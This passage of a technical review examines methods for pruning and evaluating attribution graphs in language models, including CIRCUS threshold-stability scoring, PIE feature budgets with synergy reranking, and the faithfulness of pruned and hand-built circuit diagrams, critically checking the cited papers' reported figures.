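*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* deals with such fragments in a final step. It takes the hidden state at the last layer and last token as the target and keeps only the nodes that can still reach it by following edges forward. In the invented graph, this deletes W and Q and leaves P with three tokens.

*SCAN* uses a more local test and deletes nodes that no longer contribute to any other node. A single pass would remove Q, which has no outgoing edge left, but not W, which still has its edge to Q when the pass begins. Repeating the test until nothing changes gives the same result as the search for paths, because in a graph without cycles every path from a surviving node must eventually end, and the target is the only remaining node with no outgoing edge.

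Neither test checks whether a node still connects to the prompt. If the cuts had removed all ten edges into P, both tests would still keep P because its edge to T is intact. P would then look like a starting point of the computation. To keep only complete routes, a tool would also have to search forwards from the tokens, which could leave very little of a graph with many broken chains.

Removing fragments makes the graph smaller and tidier. It doesn't change the replacement and completeness scores if deleted nodes count as error, because the random walk never reaches the fragments.

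Deleting a disconnected token can remove a useful warning. A reader who sees E2 on its own in the seven-node graph can tell that a route is missing, but the connectivity filter deletes E2. Putting back F2 instead would add one node, reconnect E2 to the output and raise the replacement score from 0.45 to 0.65.

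## CIRCUS: the same graph pruned with many threshold settings

A pruned graph depends on both the language model and the two thresholds, which Ameisen and colleagues chose by hand. A reader who sees the graph at one setting can't tell which edges would remain at another. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) proposes pruning the same attribution graph with many pairs of thresholds and treating the edges that remain every time as the reliable part.

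### Edge stability

Each setting is a pair of numbers, a node threshold and an edge threshold. With B settings, an edge e gets a stability score:

s(e) = number of settings in which e survives / B

Parekh sorts the edges that survive in at least one setting into three tiers. Core edges survive in every setting, contingent edges in at least half but not all, and noise edges in fewer than half.

The method takes little extra time because it computes the full graph only once. Pruning the graph repeatedly and counting the results took 0.19 seconds per prompt, which added 5.5% to the running time.

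*The Parliament in the Model*, Parekh's blog post about the method, describes a broader version. In that version, the settings also differ in attribution method and set of examples, and the "strict consensus" consists of edges that survive in more than half of the settings. In the paper, only the thresholds vary, and a core edge has to survive in every setting. The results below are for the method in the paper.

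### Nested and crossed settings

If each setting keeps all the edges of the previous one and adds more, the core is the smallest graph. The seven-node graph from earlier sections is an example. Each setting below keeps the smallest set of nodes that reaches the threshold, then does the same for edges.

| Node threshold | Edge threshold | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | F1 to L, E1 to F1 |
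| 80% | 90% | the same two, and R to F1 |
| 90% | 98% | the same three, and F2 to L, E2 to F2, R to L |

The edges F1 to L and E1 to F1 survive three times and form the core. R to F1 survives twice, so it is contingent, and the last three edges are noise. Pruning once at 80% and 80% would have given the same core. The tier called noise contains the whole route from token E2 through F2, which carries 20% of the walks in the full graph.

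Parekh avoids nesting by pairing low node thresholds with high edge thresholds, and vice versa. For example, when one graph is pruned with thresholds of 80% for nodes and 98% for edges, four edges survive: F1 to L, E1 to F1, R to F1 and R to L. With thresholds of 90% and 80%, F2 also survives the node pass. The algorithm scores edges only among the surviving nodes, so R's two edges now rank below the stronger edges on the route through F2 and are removed. The four surviving edges are F1 to L, E1 to F1, F2 to L and E2 to F2. Neither pruned graph contains the other, and the core is the two edges they share, F1 to L and E1 to F1.

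This core differs from both graphs that produced it, but it is the same core as before, and pruning once at 80% and 80% still gives it. In crossed settings, one setting has the strictest node threshold and another has the strictest edge threshold, so their core will often resemble the graph from a single setting that is strict on both. The match may not be exact in larger graphs, because edge scores depend on which nodes survive.

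When the settings are nested, the core reproduces the tightest one. Parekh says this correctly in the description of the method but names the loosest in the results section, where the settings are (0.6, 0.95), (0.8, 0.98) and (0.9, 0.99). The first number is the node threshold, and a lower threshold keeps less, so (0.6, 0.95) is the tightest. A test in a longer version of the paper confirms that this setting determines the core, since leaving it out increased the core from 625 edges to 6,917, while leaving out either of the others changed nothing.

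### The forty-fold reduction

The abstract describes the core as about 40 times smaller than the union, the set of edges that survive in at least one setting. This figure matches a single run with the three nested settings, probably on the prompt "The capital of France is". In that run, the union had 25,478 edges and the core had 625, a ratio of about 41.

Because these settings are nested, the size of each pruned graph follows from the published counts:

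| Setting | Edges kept | Edges added | Tier of the added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.95 | 625 | 625 | core |
| 0.8, 0.98 (default) | 6,917 | 6,292 | contingent |
| 0.9, 0.99 | 25,478 | 18,561 | noise |

The reported overlaps agree with this reading. Parekh measures overlap by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two graphs share divided by the number that appear in either. For nested graphs, this is the number of edges in the smaller graph divided by the number in the larger. The ratios here are 0.02, 0.09 and 0.27, with an average of 0.13. Parekh reports a range of 0.025 to 0.27 and the same average.

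The reduction therefore compares the tightest setting with the loosest, so it would change with either and doesn't measure how much unreliable structure the method removed. The 2.5% of edges that survived in every setting are all the edges in the graph at (0.6, 0.95), and the 73% that survived in fewer than half are the edges that only (0.9, 0.99) kept. When Parekh used three slightly different nested settings, the tightest of which was (0.65, 0.94), the core grew to 887 edges.

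The table shows how sensitive a pruned graph is to its thresholds. Moving from the default to 0.9 and 0.99 almost quadrupled the number of edges, while moving instead to 0.6 and 0.95 removed 91% of them. Graphs pruned with nine crossed settings also differed a great deal. The average Jaccard index between two settings was 0.33 on one language model and 0.35 on another. At an index of one third, two graphs of equal size share half of their edges.

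### Influence retained

Parekh ran the main experiment on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B with 50 prompts and Llama-3.2-1B with 20. The prompts were short factual completions, such as capitals, arithmetic and trivia. The main measure is called "influence retained":

influence retained = sum of |weights| of the selected edges / sum of |weights| of all edges in the full graph

This measure adds up raw edge weights and, despite its name, doesn't use a node's influence on the output. A large edge into an unimportant feature therefore counts for more than a small edge into the output. In the seven-node graph, the core edges have weights of 6 and 3, and the six edges into L and F1 have a combined absolute weight of 14. The weights of the two edges from E2 haven't been specified so far because they don't affect any node's influence. If each is 1, the core retains 9/16, or 56%. If each is 50, the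 core retains 9/114, or 8%. In both cases, the route through the core carries 45% of the walks.

Parekh compared each core with two other subsets of the union with the same number of edges. The first contained the edges with the highest influence. The second contained edges chosen at random, and Parekh averaged its results over ten draws.

| Model and settings | Influence retained by core | Prompts where core beat top-ranked edges | Prompts where core beat random edges | Prompts where core equalled one setting |
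|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 3 nested | 0.82 | 50 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Gemma, 5 crossed | 0.82 | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Gemma, 9 crossed | 0.81 | 47 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Llama, 3 nested | 0.89 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama, 5 crossed | 0.88 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama, 9 crossed | 0.89 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With five crossed settings on Gemma, the core did no better than random edges on 30 of the 50 prompts. Parekh emphasises the nine-setting results, where the core beat random edges more often. But the large difference between the two results means that the evaluation depends on which settings are used, much as an ordinary pruned graph depends on its thresholds.

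The losses to random edges are also hard to reconcile with the formula. In the nested run with 625 core edges, a random draw of 625 edges from the union would hold 2.5% of the union's weight on average, while the core held 78% of the full graph's weight. With nine crossed settings, the core can't make up a larger share of the union than the overlap between any two settings, so random draws should average at most about a third of the weight on Gemma, against 81% for the core. The core should therefore almost always hold more weight than random edges, yet it failed to beat them on 13 of 50 prompts in both cases. Either the program didn't use the published formula, or it didn't draw the random edges as described.

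The core's wins over the top-ranked edges raise a similar problem. The 625 heaviest edges in the union have the largest total weight of any 625 edges in it, so the core could at best tie with them. Since the core won on most prompts, the edges must have been ranked by some other quantity, perhaps the edge score of Ameisen and colleagues. The comparison then uses total weight to evaluate edges that weren't chosen to maximise it.

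Parekh also compared the core with the best single setting for each prompt. At the same number of edges, the best setting beat the core on 44 of 50 Gemma prompts and 14 of 20 Llama prompts. Parekh objects that nobody can know the best setting without a ground truth for each input. But influence retained can be calculated from the edge weights alone, so a program that has already pruned the graph nine times could calculate it for each setting and pick the highest. The advantage may be small, since Parekh reports that the core was always within two percentage points of the best setting.

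A later abstract of *CIRCUS*, for the International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a 28-fold reduction that retains 86% of the graph's "causal influence". It also reports an advantage on 94% of Gemma prompts and 95% of Llama prompts. These are the same proportions as in the March paper, where the method beat top-ranked edges on 47 of 50 and 19 of 20 prompts. In the March paper, Parekh calls retained influence a structural proxy and "not a causal measure".

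### Tests in the running model

To test whether the core matters to the model itself, Parekh used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. On 20 prompts, the paper gives these average recoveries, measured as a change in the logit of the answer:

| Patched nodes | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Core | 19.4 |
| Random, same number | 6.8 |
| Matched to the core by influence, same number | 1.6 |
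| All nodes in the union | 34.2 |

The core recovered 57% as much as the whole union. Nodes matched by influence did worse than random ones, which is odd because influence predicted the effect of switching features off in tests by Ameisen and colleagues.

The paper's two versions describe the experiment differently. In the shorter one, Parekh copied activations from a prompt with a different answer and measured the shift towards that answer. In the longer one, Parekh damaged the run by setting random parts of the residual stream to zero, then restored the original values at selected layers and tokens. Both versions give the same averages for core, random and matched nodes, but the ceiling is 34.2 in the shorter version and 22.2 in the longer one.

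When Parekh damaged the run with activations from another prompt instead of zeros, the recoveries fell to 7.3 for the core, 3.5 for random nodes and 0.4 for matched nodes. The core recovered more than random nodes on 12 of 20 prompts and more than matched nodes on 13, but neither count was statistically significant in a sign test. Ablating the core lowered the answer's logit by 22.2 on average, compared with 20.1 for random nodes and 16.1 for matched nodes.

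Restoring the residual stream at one layer and token restores everything the model represents there, including features outside the core. Many core nodes probably lie at the last token in late layers, because edges close to the output tend to score highly. If so, patching those locations would restore much of the answer whichever features the graph showed. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that certain layers and tokens matter than that the core's features do, and it doesn't test individual edges.

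Parekh tested edges only within the graph, by deleting one at a time and recalculating the total influence. The Spearman correlation between an edge's stability and the resulting drop in influence was 0.29. Parekh considers a moderate value unsurprising because there are only three possible stability scores. The average drop was about 18 times larger for edges kept in all three settings than for edges kept in two. Even a high correlation would have shown only that stable edges are strong edges in the graph, because Parekh never ran the language model with those edges removed.

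As further evidence of faithfulness, Parekh compares how influence divides among the output tokens in a selection of edges with how it divides in the full graph. The KL divergence averaged 0.001 for the core and 0.40 for the top-ranked edges, though a few extreme prompts account for much of the 0.40. The core therefore keeps the balance between output tokens, but this result also comes from the graph alone and doesn't compare the model's predictions before and after an intervention.

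### What agreement between thresholds can show

Parekh adapted the method from statistics, where Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced it in *Stability Selection* (2008) to find the few variables that matter among thousands of candidates. Their method repeatedly draws a random half of the data, runs a selection procedure on it at a range of penalties, and records how often each variable is selected at each penalty. A variable counts as stable if its selection frequency reaches a cutoff π at one or more penalties.

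They illustrate it with 115 samples of a bacterium, using the activity of 4,088 genes to predict vitamin B2 production. They shuffled the values of all but six genes, so the shuffled genes could have no real connection to the vitamin. With an ordinary selection procedure, only three of the six stood out. Counting how often each gene was selected across random halves of the data made at least four stand out, and a version that also randomised the selection separated all six from the shuffled genes.

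The method also limits the expected number of false selections V:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × p)

Here p is the number of candidates, q is the average number selected from half the data over the whole range of penalties, and π is above one half. With 4,088 genes, q = 50 and π = 0.9, the limit is 2,500/(0.8 × 4,088), or about 0.76 false genes. The result assumes that the irrelevant variables are statistically interchangeable and that the original procedure is no worse than guessing.

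CIRCUS replaces the range of penalties with a range of thresholds and drops the random halves of the data. Parekh acknowledges that the stability score therefore has no such guarantee. Rerunning a setting on the same graph gives exactly the same edges, so s(e) is a count over settings a researcher chose and doesn't estimate the probability that an edge is real.

The word "noise" also means something different here. A shuffled gene has no connection to the vitamin at any penalty, but an edge that survives only at high thresholds does make a small contribution to its target in the local replacement model. In the nested run, Parekh found 6,214 edges outside the core that together carried 45% of the influence, and writes in the longer version that "low-agreement edges are not mere noise". The three-tier rule would label 2,497 of these edges noise because they appeared in only one of the three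 settings.

Stability across thresholds is mostly a coarse version of the ranking that pruning already uses. In a grid of 25 settings, the edges that survived in every setting had about 70 times the average influence of those that survived in only one. A rule that keeps the most influential edges should produce this result. A concept split over many weak features would end up in the noise tier for the same reason a single threshold prunes it. In the earlier example of canceling inputs, paths from feature U would survive even strict settings, although switching U off leaves the output unchanged.

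The score is still useful for checking a particular claim. If a researcher's account of a prompt depends on an edge that disappears when the node threshold moves from 0.80 to 0.75, readers should know that. An edge that survives a wide range of settings at least doesn't depend on one arbitrary cutoff. Testing whether the model relies on that edge requires an intervention, and no setting can restore what the original graph left out, such as how attention patterns form.

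Choices other than thresholds also affect the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied the data resampling, the method of combining scores, the intervention type, the estimation method and the pruning, and obtained many different circuits for a single task in GPT-2 Small. *Certified Circuits* addresses the dependence on data by repeatedly running a discovery method on random subsets of the examples. It keeps only components whose inclusion provably would not change if someone added, removed or replaced a limited number of examples. An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so a comparable test would need graphs of several prompts that ought to involve the same mechanism.

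## PIE: running the model on only the retained features

A pruned attribution graph describes a run in which the discarded features were still active. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) apply a stricter test in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*. They keep a fixed number of features for each prompt, run the replacement model with only those, and compare the result with the original model's behaviour.

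The main aim of PIE is to save money. One language model describes each feature and a second checks the description, which costs about 2.35 cents per feature. A prompt has on average 4,188 active feature occurrences in Llama-3.2-1B, so describing all of them would cost about $98, while describing 100 costs at most $2.35.

An occurrence is one feature at one token position, the same unit as a feature node in an attribution graph. PIE keeps a fixed number of occurrences per prompt, called the budget K. With K = 100, it keeps 100 occurrences whether a few features dominate the computation or it is spread across thousands. A cumulative threshold instead fixes the share of influence to keep, so the number of nodes varies.

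The run also differs from the local replacement model that Hanna and Ameisen use, which matches the original output by construction. Chen and colleagues describe their run as the replacement model restricted to the retained features, but they don't specify whether it includes error terms or frozen attention patterns, or what values the discarded features take. These choices could change the results considerably.

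### Scoring a feature occurrence

PIE needs two versions of each prompt. The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt changes a detail that the answer depends on. For example, one clean prompt describes an argument between Arthur and Ruby and ends with "afterwards Ruby said to", so the correct next word is "Arthur". A corrupted version could swap the names so the answer becomes "Ruby".

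The method, called feature attribution patching (FAP), scores feature f at token position t as follows:

score(f, t) = sum over sites s of Δa(f, t) × (W(f→s) · g(s, t))

Here Δa is the feature's activation on the clean prompt minus its activation on the corrupted one. A site is a place in a later layer that the feature writes to, and W(f→s) is the feature's decoder vector for that site. The gradient g(s, t) measures how much a small change at the site changes a chosen metric, such as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one.

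Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, so Δa is 3. It writes to two sites, where the dot products of the decoder and the gradient are 0.5 and −0.1. Its score is 3 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.2. PIE calculates this score for every active occurrence and keeps the K occurrences with the largest absolute scores.

This ranking can differ a lot from a ranking by influence. A feature that is equally active on both prompts scores zero, however much it contributes to the output. FAP also keeps the signs of contributions when it adds them, so opposing contributions can cancel. In the earlier example of inputs that cancel, FAP would give the top-ranked feature U a score of zero if the gradient includes both of U's opposing routes.

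The score is an estimate because the gradient describes only small changes. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass per prompt, while switching off each active feature in turn takes more than 4,000 forward passes.

### Measuring faithfulness

Chen and colleagues measure the result in two ways. The first is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the restricted model's, taken at the last token. The second is faithfulness, the share of the original logit difference that the retained features recover:

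faithfulness = (L(C) − L(∅)) / (L(M) − L(∅))

L(M) is the logit difference in the full model, L(C) is the difference with only the retained features, and L(∅) is the difference in the fully corrupted baseline. A score of 1 means full recovery, and 0 means no improvement on the baseline.

The same faithfulness score can correspond to different behaviour, depending on the baseline. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, which makes the correct name about 55 times as likely as the wrong one. If the baseline is 0, a faithfulness of 0.40 means a difference of 1.6, and the correct name is five times as likely. If the baseline is −2, the same 0.40 means a difference of 0.4, and the correct name is 1.5 times as likely.

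### Results at five budgets

Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B with publicly available cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on two tasks. Indirect object identification uses prompts like the one about Arthur and Ruby. In the docstring task, the model continues a Python function's documentation with the name of an argument.

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of faithfulness across 2,000 indirect-object prompts. It uses FAP-Synergy, a variant of FAP that had the best or joint best mean at budgets up to 200. The percentages give K as a share of the average number of active occurrences, which is 5,190 for Gemma.

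| K | Share of active features, Llama | Faithfulness, Llama | Share of active features, Gemma | Faithfulness, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2% | 0.30 ± 0.16 | 1.0% | 0.34 ± 0.40 |
| 100 | 2.4% | 0.35 ± 0.15 | 1.9% | 0.40 ± 0.44 |
| 200 | 4.8% | 0.43 ± 0.16 | 3.9% | 0.55 ± 0.46 |
| 400 | 9.6% | 0.58 ± 0.18 | 7.7% | 0.74 ± 0.51 |
| 800 | 19.1% | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 15.4% | 0.90 ± 0.52 |

Even 200 features recover only about half of the logit difference. Chen and colleagues focus on budgets up to 200 because people find larger sets hard to understand, and they report the last two rows in an appendix. The larger budgets in those rows recover substantially more. On Llama, the first 100 features recover 0.35, and the next 700 add 0.41.

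The benefit of each added feature also declines slowly. On Llama, faithfulness rises by 0.08 when the budget grows from 100 to 200 features and by 0.15 when it grows from 200 to 400, so each feature in the second group adds nearly as much on average as each one in the first. These figures fit a small group of strong features plus many weaker ones that also matter, whereas Chen and colleagues conclude that the relevant computation lies in "a tiny causal core".

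Scores on Gemma vary widely. At K = 50, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so the mean is a poor guide to the score on any one prompt. Scores can fall below 0 if the retained features do worse than the corrupted baseline, and rise above 1 if they produce a larger logit difference in favour of the correct name than the full model does. The formula may exaggerate the spread. If the logit differences of the full model and the baseline are only 0.5 apart on a prompt, a change of 0.5 in the restricted model's logit difference changes the score by 1.

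The KL divergence falls steadily as the budget grows. These are the means for FAP-Synergy:

| K | Indirect object, Llama | Indirect object, Gemma | Docstring, Llama | Docstring, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 800 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

If the original model put all its probability on one token, a KL divergence of 1.22 (using natural logarithms) would mean that the restricted model gave that token a probability of about 30%, and 0.22 would mean about 80%. In a separate tuning run with K = 100, the restricted model's prediction differed from the original model's on 45% of 500 indirect-object prompts.

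The docstring values are lower, but Chen and colleagues report no faithfulness scores for that task, so the lower values don't show that the retained features explain it better. On Gemma, keeping the most active features gives a KL divergence of 0.43 at budgets of 50, 100 and 200, so keeping more features doesn't improve the result. FAP-Synergy reaches 0.40 with 50 features, which is only slightly better. Much of the agreement at small budgets may therefore not depend on which features PIE keeps.

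Small budgets also make the retained features look easier to explain. Chen and colleagues score the clarity of each feature's description by having a language model write new text from it and checking whether the feature activates on that text. On the docstring task with Llama, base FAP's average clarity was 0.73 at K = 50 and 0.63 at K = 100. The larger set contains all of the smaller one, so the features it adds are harder to describe. A researcher who looked only at clarity would prefer the smaller set, although it reproduces less of the model's behaviour.

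### Features that matter only together

A ranking that scores each feature separately can miss features that have little effect alone but a large effect together. Chen and colleagues measure this with pairwise synergy:

synergy(b, c) = M({b, c}) − M({b}) − M({c})

M is the amount of the metric that a set of features recovers relative to the baseline. Three invented pairs, each recovering 0.6 in total, show the possibilities:

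| Pair | First feature alone | Second feature alone | Both | Synergy | Loss from switching off one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed together | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0.5 |
| Independent | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Substitutes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

Positive synergy can arise when a later feature has a threshold. If that feature needs an input of 5 to become active, two earlier features that supply 3 each will activate it only when both are present.

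Chen and colleagues give an example from Llama. One feature in the first layer responds to tokens that start with J, and base FAP placed it just below the cutoff. It has a synergy of about 0.156 with a later-layer feature that responds to given names. The researchers suggest that the spelling cue strengthens the later feature's response to names such as "Jacob". The same J feature has a synergy of −0.375 with a feature specific to "Jacob", probably because the two carry overlapping information.

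### Reranking near the cutoff

Measuring synergy for every pair would take far too many runs, since 4,188 features form almost nine million pairs. FAP-Synergy measures it only for features near the cutoff:

1. Rank all occurrences by FAP score and divide the candidates into a core of high-scoring features and a boundary group around the cutoff.
2. Express each boundary feature's score relative to the median score in the core.
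3. Pick eight core features at random, measure the boundary feature's synergy with each, and take the median.
4. Divide that median by the median individual effect of the eight partners, and replace a negative result with zero.
5. Add three times this value to the relative score from step 2, and fill the remaining places with the highest totals.

Suppose one place is left. Feature X has a relative score of 0.50 and no synergy, while feature Y has a relative score of 0.44 and a synergy of 0.04. Y's total is 0.44 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.56, so Y takes the place that base FAP would have given to X. Negative synergy counts as zero, so a feature that substitutes for a core feature keeps its original score.

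The gain is clearest at K = 50. On the indirect-object task, base FAP has a KL divergence of 1.33 on Llama and 0.91 on Gemma, and reranking lowers these to 1.22 and 0.82. Base FAP needs 75 features to reach about the same values (1.22 and 0.81), so reranking leaves a third fewer features to describe at that level of accuracy. Neither set reproduces the model closely, and Llama restricted to the reranked features has a faithfulness of only 0.30. The paper's discussion gives 0.30 as base FAP's faithfulness, but its results table lists 0.27.

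At K = 100 the improvement is only 0.01 on both models, and at K = 200 the two methods tie. When Chen and colleagues tuned the settings at K = 100, the best combination lowered the KL divergence by about 0.001 from 1.14. Reranking changes only the last few features selected, which are less important when the budget is larger.

The procedure can also miss groups of features that matter jointly. It compares boundary features only with the core, so two boundary features that depend on each other can both miss the cutoff. Because it takes the median synergy, it also overlooks a feature that works with only one of its eight partners.

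Synergy also doesn't solve the problem of a concept split over many features. If the features' effects are additive, every pair has zero synergy, so reranking doesn't move any of them up.

### Why ranking by single ablations stalls

Measuring each feature's effect directly seems more reliable than estimating it from a gradient. Chen and colleagues tried this with what they call feature activation patching, which replaces one feature's activation at a time and ranks features by the change in the metric. The table shows the KL divergence on the indirect-object task with Llama.

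| K | Ranked by single ablations | Ranked by base FAP |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| 200 | 1.22 | 0.85 |
| 400 | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| 800 | 1.13 | 0.22 |

Single ablations do better at K = 50, but adding 750 more features barely helps. Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy among the features. In the invented example, switching off either of the two substitutes alone changes nothing, so both rank last, but dropping both loses 0.6.

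On an average prompt, only about 255 features in Llama and 185 in Gemma had any measurable effect when changed one at a time. The method cannot rank the rest, so once it has included those features, it selects any others at random.

This explains the flat results at large budgets, but the improvement on Llama had already stalled between budgets of 50 and 200, when there were still enough features with measurable effects to fill the budget. A feature ranks high in this test if removing it hurts the model's performance while all the other features are present. The same feature may do little when most of the others are absent. The earlier single-feature tests of influence have the same limitation.

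The method is also slow. Ranking features for 2,000 prompts took about 200 hours on one GPU, compared with about 24 hours for FAP at budgets up to 200.

### Cooperating attention heads

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with attribution scores. It also used the indirect-object task, but its circuits were made of attention heads and whole MLPs in GPT-2 Small, not transcoder features.

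In this model, certain heads copy a name from the prompt to the output. Others, called S-inhibition heads, stop them from copying the name of the sentence's subject. They act through other heads, and their own attribution scores are low. When Gu and colleagues removed about 94% of the edges using attribution alone, the circuit lost some of its S-inhibition heads.

The hybrid method uses attribution only to make a first selection that keeps many edges. It then learns a mask over those edges, adjusting all its values together to keep the circuit's output close to the full model's while removing enough edges. The method kept the four S-inhibition heads that the paper highlights.

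| Method | Accuracy | KL divergence | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution alone | 0.698 | not reported | 4 seconds |
| Learned mask alone | 0.772 | 0.190 | 2,921 seconds |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 0.188 | 1,579 seconds |

Accuracy here means agreement with a circuit that earlier researchers found by hand. The hybrid gives similar results to learning a mask over all edges and takes 46% less time. The study covers only one task on one small model, and the researchers had not yet optimised the first step. It still supports keeping weak candidates until a method can evaluate them together, because the second step can't restore an edge that the first has removed.

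### Small circuits that perform well for the wrong reasons

A set of components can also perform well on its own without showing how the full model works. The evidence comes from another kind of circuit. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which most weights are zero, then pruned them to isolate the parts responsible for simple tasks.

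*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, reports a replication with small two-layer models. The results mostly confirm that sparse models have smaller circuits than ordinary ones at the same performance, and that the circuits look interpretable. But the post also identifies several ways a circuit could perform well and still misrepresent the model.

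In one test, the pruned model had to do a meaningless task, continuing "when rita went to the woods," with "when" and the same sentence about Leo with "is". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning had therefore assembled a circuit for a behaviour that the original model had no reason to learn.

Another test checked how circuits behave on new prompts. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. The author pruned using only prompts in which the two names had different genders. On those prompts, a circuit can succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, without using the first. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low enough error, but many of these produced circuits that used only this shortcut. These circuits failed when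 both names had the same gender, although the original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on such prompts.

Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. In one pruned circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but in the original model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question.

The pruning method in these experiments searches directly for a small set of nodes with low task error, so it has many chances to find an accidental solution. The author expects attribution graphs to be more faithful because their pruning does not optimise for task performance in this way, but did not test them. PIE is less prone to this problem than a learned mask because it mostly ranks features by a fixed formula. However, its scores still favour features that affect the metric Chen and colleagues use to judge the result.

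The transcoder can introduce a similar problem before any pruning. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model whose true computation is known to show that a CLT can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations and still match the model's behaviour. PIE's faithfulness score would not reveal this, because it compares only outputs.

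### What a failed run says about a displayed graph

The low scores at K = 100 show that those features are not enough to reproduce the model's behaviour, but a pruned graph of similar size may still include the main mechanism. A feature can have the role the graph gives it and still fail to work once the other features are removed.

Suppose feature T activates only when its input exceeds 5. In the original run, it receives 4 from feature S and 0.1 from each of 40 weak features, for a total of 8. A graph that shows only S and T correctly identifies T's largest source of input. But if a researcher runs the model with only those two features, the entire route disappears, because T receives only 4 and needs the weak features as a group to become active.

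The missing support may have little to do with the task. In the weight-sparse replication, the author looked for nodes that were absent from the circuits but whose removal harmed the full model. Many of these nodes had activations with no obvious meaning, and the author suspects that the nodes mainly keep other activations in their normal range, much as a constant would. The model can need such nodes to run even if they don't help a reader understand how it chose an answer.

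PIE's comparison with random selection suggests that the test is very sensitive to missing features. Chen and colleagues found that about 4,000 randomly chosen active features were needed to match the KL divergence of the top 100. For Llama, 4,000 is about 95% of an average prompt's active features, yet this random set has a KL divergence of 1.13, far worse than the 0.22 reached by the top 800. Either losing a few important features greatly worsens the result, or adding features does not steadily improve it. In both cases, a poor score is weak evidence that the main mechanism is absent.

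The budgets also differ from the size of a typical displayed graph. The two-step algorithm's default settings usually keep about a tenth of the nodes, which on these prompts is closer to K = 400 than to K = 100. But Chen and colleagues did not run their test on features chosen by influence, so their scores at K = 400 aren't an estimate for such a graph either.

A commenter on the weight-sparse post proposes a test that relies less on one artificial run. It keeps the chosen nodes and switches off different subsets of the others, including subsets selected to do as much harm as possible. If the output stays close to the original for every subset, the result probably doesn't depend on the effects of the missing nodes happening to cancel out. The S and T graph would still fail this test whenever most of the 40 weak features were switched off, so a researcher would have to find out what the missing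 features contribute before concluding that the graph had the wrong mechanism.

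## From a pruned graph to a diagram chosen by hand

Automatic pruning often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many to take in at a glance. To make the smaller circuit diagrams in research papers, a person picks some of the remaining nodes and merges those with similar roles.

Calling the result readable can mean that it has few enough nodes for a person to inspect, or that it gives a short and accurate account of how the model computed its output. Removing nodes makes the graph easier to inspect, but it also makes the account less accurate if those nodes contributed to the output.

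### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They wanted to know whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas or has memorised the completion.

The researchers labelled features in the pruned graph by looking at the text that activates them, then merged features with related meanings into groups called supernodes. In their diagram, one route runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and another runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". They conclude that the model reasons in two steps but also uses a shortcut in parallel.

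To build such a diagram, a researcher first pins nodes (selects them for display). Neuronpedia's *Graph Updates* describes users choosing a subgraph based on their hypotheses about the model's reasoning, then testing it by steering, or strengthening and weakening features in the running model. Users are therefore likely to leave out features that fit none of their hypotheses.

The researcher then merges the pinned nodes into groups. Ameisen and colleagues group features by the contexts that activate them, the tokens they promote or the edges they share, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They prefer groups whose members affect later nodes in the same direction, so that opposite effects don't cancel within a single arrow.

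Merging features into a supernode also hides differences between them. In Ameisen and colleagues' basketball example, the "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the player. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering features, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

A public graph of almost the same prompt on the smaller model Gemma-2-2B gives an idea of how much this process removes. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, counts 22 pinned features in five supernodes in this hand-made version. That is about 2% of the 1,182 features left in Birardi's own graph of the prompt after a cutoff on cumulative influence, although the two graphs probably use different transcoders.

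Lindsey and colleagues tested the Haiku diagram by inhibiting one supernode at a time. They fixed the labels and groups beforehand so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but largely spared "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but largely spared "Texas". When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

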